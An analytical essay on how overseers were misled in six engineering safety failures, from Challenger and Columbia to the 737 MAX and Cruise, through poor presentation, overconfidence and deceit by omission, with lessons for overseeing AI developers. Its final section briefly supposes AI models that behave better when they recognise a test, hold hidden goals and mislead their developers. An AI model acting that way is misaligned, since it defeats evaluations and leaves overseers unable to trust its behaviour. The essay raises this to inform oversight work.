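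Hendrie (1979), chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, sent Congress the commission's response to the review of the Reactor Safety Study by Lewis's group. The group could not tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, but believed that their error bounds were in general "greatly understated". The data were often thin, and the study team had not been able to quantify common-cause failures, in which one event disables several safeguards at once. The group also found that the study's summary described the full report poorly and underemphasized the uncertainty. Lewis told the commission that the summary was written as a public statement that reactors were safe compared with other risks.

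In January 1979 the commission withdrew any endorsement of the summary and declared the study's overall risk figure unreliable. It told staff to send the review to all known recipients of the study and to include it with any further copies. Ten weeks later a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident made the earlier confidence look even less justified, although it killed nobody directly and so did not refute the estimate of deaths.

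The main failure was a mismatch between the report and its summary, but the report's error bounds were also too narrow. The outside comment process should have caught both problems. According to the press release, the authors had carefully considered more than 1,800 pages of comments, but Lewis's group found that the authors had ignored or evaded some cogent ones.

The commission disowned the 1975 report's summary and one of its numbers, but supported wider use of the study's methods. The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* left out these qualifications, telling television viewers that the commission had withdrawn its endorsement of the report.

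### Challenger, 1986

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated, asked people at NASA how likely a shuttle was to be lost on any one flight. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he reported answers ranging from about 1 in 100, mostly from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from management.

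NASA management's estimate of the shuttle's reliability implied that the agency could launch one every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. The range safety officer had looked at earlier rocket flights, of which 121 out of nearly 2,900 failed. Feynman thought a failure rate of 1 in 50 was reasonable for mature designs and that special care might bring it below 1 in 100. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center put the chance of failure for the shuttle's main engines alone at 1 in 300, while the managers they reported to put it at 1 in 100,000.

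The shuttle had flown too few times to settle the matter. All 24 flights had succeeded, but there would have been a 79% chance of that even if the true chance of loss were 1 in 100 per flight. By the rule of three, 24 flights without a loss give a 95% upper bound of only about 1 in 8. NASA eventually flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two, or about 1 in 68, which is close to the engineers' estimate.

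Feynman offered two explanations for management's figure. NASA may have wanted to assure the government of its "perfection and success" to keep its funding, or managers may have sincerely believed the number, which would show an "almost incredible lack of communication" with their engineers. He did not claim to know whether it was deceit or overconfidence. One document he quoted makes the second explanation plausible. It argued that because the shuttle carried people, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be, and a manager who confused the two could sincerely report a requirement as an estimate.

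Managers similarly claimed "a safety factor of three" for the O-rings, because hot gas had eroded a ring by a third of its radius on an earlier flight, while in a test a ring had failed only when cut a full radius deep. But the designers had not intended the rings to erode at all, so Feynman treated any erosion as a sign that nobody understood the joint.

Warnings also lost detail as they moved up the organisation. After a cold launch in January 1985 damaged several seals, staff prepared an 18-page analysis warning that low temperature made leaks more likely. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found in *An Accident Rooted in History* that this analysis was reduced to a single chart for the top-level review, with no mention of temperature. The chart described the problem as an "acceptable risk because of limited exposure and redundancy", although NASA had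 formally stopped counting the second O-ring as a backup in 1982.

NASA headquarters received a detailed briefing in August 1985 that covered every earlier case of erosion. Its recommendation was that it was "safe to continue flying" if the joints passed certain checks. The commission thought the history in the briefing was enough to require a repair before the next flight. Headquarters had much of the evidence but accepted a conclusion that did not follow from it.

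On the evening before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended against flying with the O-rings below 53°F, the coldest they had been on any earlier flight. Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center objected strongly, and Thiokol's managers reversed the recommendation after a private discussion. Robert Lund, Thiokol's head of engineering, later testified that the company normally had to show that the motor was ready, but that evening it had tried to prove the motor would fail and could not.

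According to the Presidential Commission's *The Contributing Cause of The Accident*, Marshall's director heard at about 5 a.m. that Thiokol had raised a concern and that everyone had resolved it. The officials with final authority heard nothing about the dispute and believed they were approving a launch to which no engineer objected.

The engineers had not been able to quantify their worry, and the managers had looked only at flights with damaged seals, which showed no clear pattern. The full record did show one, with heat damage to seals on all four flights at 63°F or below but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage would have been about 1 in 300. Neither NASA nor Thiokol had done this analysis, which needed no new data.

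### Columbia, 2003

A piece of insulating foam fell from Columbia's fuel tank during its launch on January 16, 2003, and struck the left wing. Boeing engineers assessed the damage for NASA while the shuttle was in orbit. *Orbiter Assessment of STS-107 ET Bipod Insulation Ramp Impact* (Parker, Chao and colleagues, 2003) presented the results in 13 slides. One was titled "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration", which a manager could easily take to mean that the heat-protecting tiles had a margin of safety.

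The last two lines of that slide were a warning that the flight was "significantly outside of test database", because the foam had a volume of 1,920 cubic inches, 640 times the 3 cubic inches of the test pieces. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) reports that later analysis reduced the ratio to 400, which still left the foam far larger than anything tested.

The "conservatism" in the title concerned Crater, the formula the engineers used to predict damage. Crater had overestimated damage in tests with small pieces, so they discounted its prediction for the flight, which at one location was a gouge 4.7 inches deep in tiles less than 3 inches thick. Edward Tufte, a specialist in presenting information, suggested "Review of Test Data Indicates Irrelevance of Two Models" as a better title.

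The fatal damage was to a carbon panel on the front edge of the wing, which the engineers covered on a different slide from the famous one about tiles. They noted at the start that they had no test data for foam striking such panels, so they used data for ice. For an impact at 20 degrees, the table gave a depth of 0.28 inches, more than the panels' thickness of 0.233 inches. But the engineers wrote that the highest reported angle, 21 degrees, was not a problem, because foam is softer than ice. When investigators fired a 1.67-pound piece of foam at a panel that July, it made a hole 16 inches across, as Warwick reported for FlightGlobal.

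The slides were badly written, and the engineering judgement behind them was also overconfident, so a clearer title would have fixed only the writing.

The engineers' overall conclusion, "safe return indicated," depended on an unfinished analysis of several missing tiles. Their briefing took 40 minutes, but the Mission Management Team, which oversaw the flight, spent three minutes on the subject. Managers had also refused the engineers' request for pictures of the wing, so the engineers had to prove there was a danger without the best evidence for it. The board called this an inverted burden of proof, since the people waiting for that proof should have had to show that the craft was safe. The same thing had happened at Thiokol.

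Columbia broke up on its return on February 1, and all seven astronauts died. Managers told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board that there had been "no safety-of-flight issue" and that they could have done nothing about one anyway. Someone who believes nothing can be done about a problem has little reason to check whether it exists.

### The Nimrod safety case

Nimrod XV230, a British military patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan on September 2, 2006, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave led the official review of the loss, published in 2009. His *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) gives the physical cause as leaking fuel that ignited on an exposed hot pipe.

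A safety case written a few years earlier should have identified this hazard. BAE Systems, the aircraft's manufacturer, prepared it with a Ministry of Defence project team, and the defence company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. The safety case rated a fuel leak in the relevant area as "improbable", although the fleet had averaged about 40 fuel leaks a year.

BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards "Open" and about 30% "Unclassified", many of them with only a vague recommendation for further work. According to the review's summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the company gave the misleading impression at handover meetings in 2004 that it had completed the task, and "deliberately did not disclose" how many hazards remained. The ministry's team and QinetiQ believed they could sign off the work.

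The failure came at acceptance, when either the ministry or its independent adviser, QinetiQ, could have discovered the problem by asking how many hazards were still open or by counting them. According to the review, QinetiQ supported the sign-off without reading BAE Systems' reports, so its support reassured the ministry without providing an independent check. Many of those involved also assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway, because it had flown for 30 years.

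The review called the production of the safety case "a story of incompetence, complacency, and cynicism", in a passage quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), BAE Systems apologised and accepted full responsibility for failings in applying its internal processes. That admission is narrower than the finding that the company had deliberately withheld information, which no court has tested. Britain's Military Aviation Authority, set up after the review, now devotes a chapter of its safety-case manual, *MASSC Issue 3*, to the pitfalls that the Nimrod case revealed.

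### Boeing's 737 MAX

Boeing added flight-control software called MCAS to its 737 MAX airliner to push the nose down in certain steep manoeuvres. The original design worked only at high speed and could move the horizontal tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. During testing in 2016, Boeing extended it to low speeds, including those just after take-off, and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The software could act on a reading from a single sensor.

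Two Boeing technical pilots told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) group responsible for pilot training requirements that MCAS operated only at high speed. In November 2016 one of them, Mark Forkner, found it operating at low speed in a simulator and wrote to the other that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". Boeing later admitted that the two did not correct their statement. In January 2017 Forkner reminded the FAA to leave MCAS out of its training report, saying it operated "way outside the normal operating envelope".

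The training group believed him and removed MCAS from the report. Pilots of earlier 737s could qualify on the new one with a short computer course. This mattered to Boeing because it had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed simulator training. Many airline pilots first heard of MCAS after a crash in Indonesia in October 2018. Regulators grounded the aircraft after a second crash, in Ethiopia, brought the deaths to 346. The same crashes led to the Delaware ruling on Boeing's board.

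As the word "unknowingly" suggests, Forkner's description had been an honest mistake until that day, because nobody had told him about the new design. After he found out, he left the description uncorrected, which prosecutors called deceit. Other Boeing staff had told the FAA officials responsible for airworthiness about the change, but those officials did not tell the FAA's training group. The group therefore relied on a description that the airworthiness officials had reason to know was out of date.

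In January 2021, prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States and agreed to defer the case. Boeing admitted the facts and agreed to pay $2.5 billion, including a criminal penalty of $243.6 million. Most of the rest was compensation for airlines. Forkner, the only person to stand trial, argued that he was a scapegoat, and a jury acquitted him in March 2022.

In 2024 the Justice Department found that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up an adequate compliance programme. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the plea deal. In May 2025 prosecutors made a new deal that required Boeing to spend about $1.1 billion on fines, compensation and safety, and asked the court to drop the charge. The judge dismissed it in November 2025, though he disagreed that this served the public interest. Boeing had admitted that its employees deceived the regulator,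 but neither the company nor any individual was convicted of the deception.

### Cruise, 2023

On October 2, 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled towards the kerb and dragged her underneath it for about 20 feet.

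Cruise staff met federal, state and city officials the next day and described the collision without mentioning the dragging. They planned to let a video show it, but connection problems probably kept officials at several meetings from seeing it clearly, and no one told them what they had missed. Cruise's written report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration that day also left out the dragging. Officials were likely to believe that the car had braked, hit a woman whom another vehicle had knocked into its path, and stayed where it was.

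Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the meetings with regulators. It blamed poor leadership, an "us versus them" attitude to officials and a fixation on correcting news reports that the Cruise car had caused the accident. But it concluded that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead regulators.

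In November 2024 Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine under a deferred prosecution agreement. It had already agreed to pay $1.5 million to the federal safety agency and $112,500 to California's utilities commission, bringing its total penalties to about $2.1 million.

The fines were small compared with the other consequences. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, its chief executive resigned, and it dismissed about a quarter of its staff. General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024. If staff had said "the car then dragged her 20 feet", California might still have suspended the permits, but it could not have accused Cruise of hiding it.

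### Telling the three faults apart

The table gives the fault that best explains each case and the evidence against treating it as the whole story:

| Case | Main fault | What complicates it |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor Safety Study | Poor presentation | The error bounds in the full report were too narrow |
| Challenger | Overconfidence | Managers reported a bitter dispute as a settled question |
| Columbia | Poor presentation | The engineers and managers also underestimated the danger |
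| Nimrod | Deceit, according to the official review | The review also blamed incompetence and complacency |
| 737 MAX | Deceit, by the company's admission | A jury acquitted the one person tried |
| Cruise | Deceit, by the company's admission | Its own inquiry did not establish any intention to mislead |

The deceit in the last three cases was largely by omission. BAE Systems did not disclose the open hazards, Boeing's pilots did not correct an old description, and Cruise's staff did not mention what the car did after it stopped. An overseer who checked only whether each sentence was true would have missed much of this. Asking Boeing what had changed since its last description would have been a better test, because Forkner would have had to answer or lie outright.

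Questioning is less likely to expose overconfidence than deception, because overconfident people answer sincerely. NASA's managers would presumably have repeated under oath their estimate that a shuttle flight had a 1 in 100,000 chance of failure. An overseer has to get a separate estimate from someone closer to the work, as Feynman did, and ask why the two differ.

Poor presentation is the easiest fault to correct. A single NASA manager could have changed the discussion by reading the tile slide to the end and asking what "1920cu in vs 3 cu in" meant. But poor presentation also helps conceal the other two faults, because someone who deliberately buries a warning can later point out that it was there.

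### Hindsight and selection

These six cases cannot show how often reassuring claims are wrong, and they probably make reassurance look less reliable than it is. They are well known because they ended badly or, with the reactor study, because a congressman was suspicious. NASA's managers had approved the 24 shuttle flights before Challenger through much the same reviews, and every crew returned safely.

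The inquiries cannot show which warning signs are useful. Suppose that a severely shortened briefing preceded every disaster. Finding one should raise an overseer's estimate of the odds of disaster by only about a tenth if 90% of successful approvals also had one, but tenfold if 10% did. The inquiries do not give that percentage because they did not examine the successes in the same detail.

Measuring how often developers overstate reliability would require a sample of safety claims chosen before anyone knew whether they were true. Mahule's study of model cards selected claims without regard to whether a disaster followed, but it measured whether developers had supported the claims, not whether they were true.

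Hindsight also makes the foam stand out as the decisive fact. When Columbia flew, NASA's list of critical items had 5,396 entries, and NASA had granted waivers for 3,233 of them. A manager who stopped work over every item would never have launched a shuttle. The board used the phrase "in hindsight" and acknowledged that the shuttle programme was extremely aggressive in reducing threats in most cases.

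Testimony after a disaster needs the same caution. The director of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center told the Challenger commission he was certain he would have objected if he had known how the engineers felt. He may well have been right, but any witness in his position would have found it hard to say otherwise.

A fairer test is whether an overseer could have found the problem at the time, from existing material, without knowing where to look. Nimrod fails this test badly, because an overseer could have found the problem by counting open items, a routine check on any safety case. Challenger is less clear, because the temperature record existed but someone had to think of including the undamaged flights. Cruise's regulators had the least chance of finding the problem, since they had no reason to suspect the car had moved again.

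Feynman also examined the shuttle's flight software and judged the system for checking it to be of the highest quality. A separate group tested each release as though it were a hostile customer, and staff treated any error it found as very serious. NASA could therefore check its work well even while it was fooling itself about the boosters, so a general verdict on its "culture" is too simple.

### What carries over to AI models

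Shortening a long assessment is just as dangerous in AI as in other industries, because information moves through companies in much the same way whatever they make. An Anthropic risk report goes through a summary, a news story and perhaps a director's notes, and some of its conditions have already dropped out along the way.

AI developers can also be tempted to reason from data that do not cover the case. A developer that tests an agent on one-hour tasks and sells it for 40-hour tasks has gone 40 times beyond its evidence. The foam that struck the shuttle Columbia exceeded its test data by a far larger ratio, but longer tasks can also bring new kinds of failure, as the larger piece of foam did. Weeks of successful public use helped persuade METR about Claude Opus 4.6. That use is real evidence, but like the shuttle's 24 flights before Challenger, it reveals little about rare disasters or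 changed conditions.

The burden of proof can also shift unintentionally. In its staff survey about that model, Anthropic followed up only with the five people who had given worrying answers. As at Thiokol, the people who raised concerns were the ones who had to defend their answers a second time, though the comparison should not be taken far because METR did not suspect strong pressure.

The 737 MAX is the closest parallel to AI models that change after they are assessed. AI developers alter models' tools, permissions and safeguards far more often than Boeing altered MCAS, and each change can make an earlier description false. They also report to several overseers, so a company could tell the EU AI Office about a change, leave California with the old description, and still believe it had informed "the regulators".

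Other features of these cases do not carry over to AI. A model may recognise a test and behave better in it, which an O-ring cannot do. Investigators settled whether foam could break a wing panel by firing foam at one, but no comparable test can show that a model has no hidden goals. A candid AI developer may therefore mislead its overseers because the model has misled the developer, a possibility that none of the engineers in these cases had to consider.

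Besides being cheap to test, AI has the advantage that a developer can withdraw a model within hours of finding a fault if the model runs only on the developer's computers, whereas NASA could not return Columbia to the launch pad after liftoff. The developer loses this advantage once it publishes the model's weights or someone steals them.

Aviation has become safer partly by learning from crashes, each of which killed a limited number of people and left wreckage to study. That method suits the ordinary failures of AI agents, such as deleted records and break-ins. It works poorly for the catastrophes in developers' risk reports, because the first one could kill thousands of people before any inquiry began.
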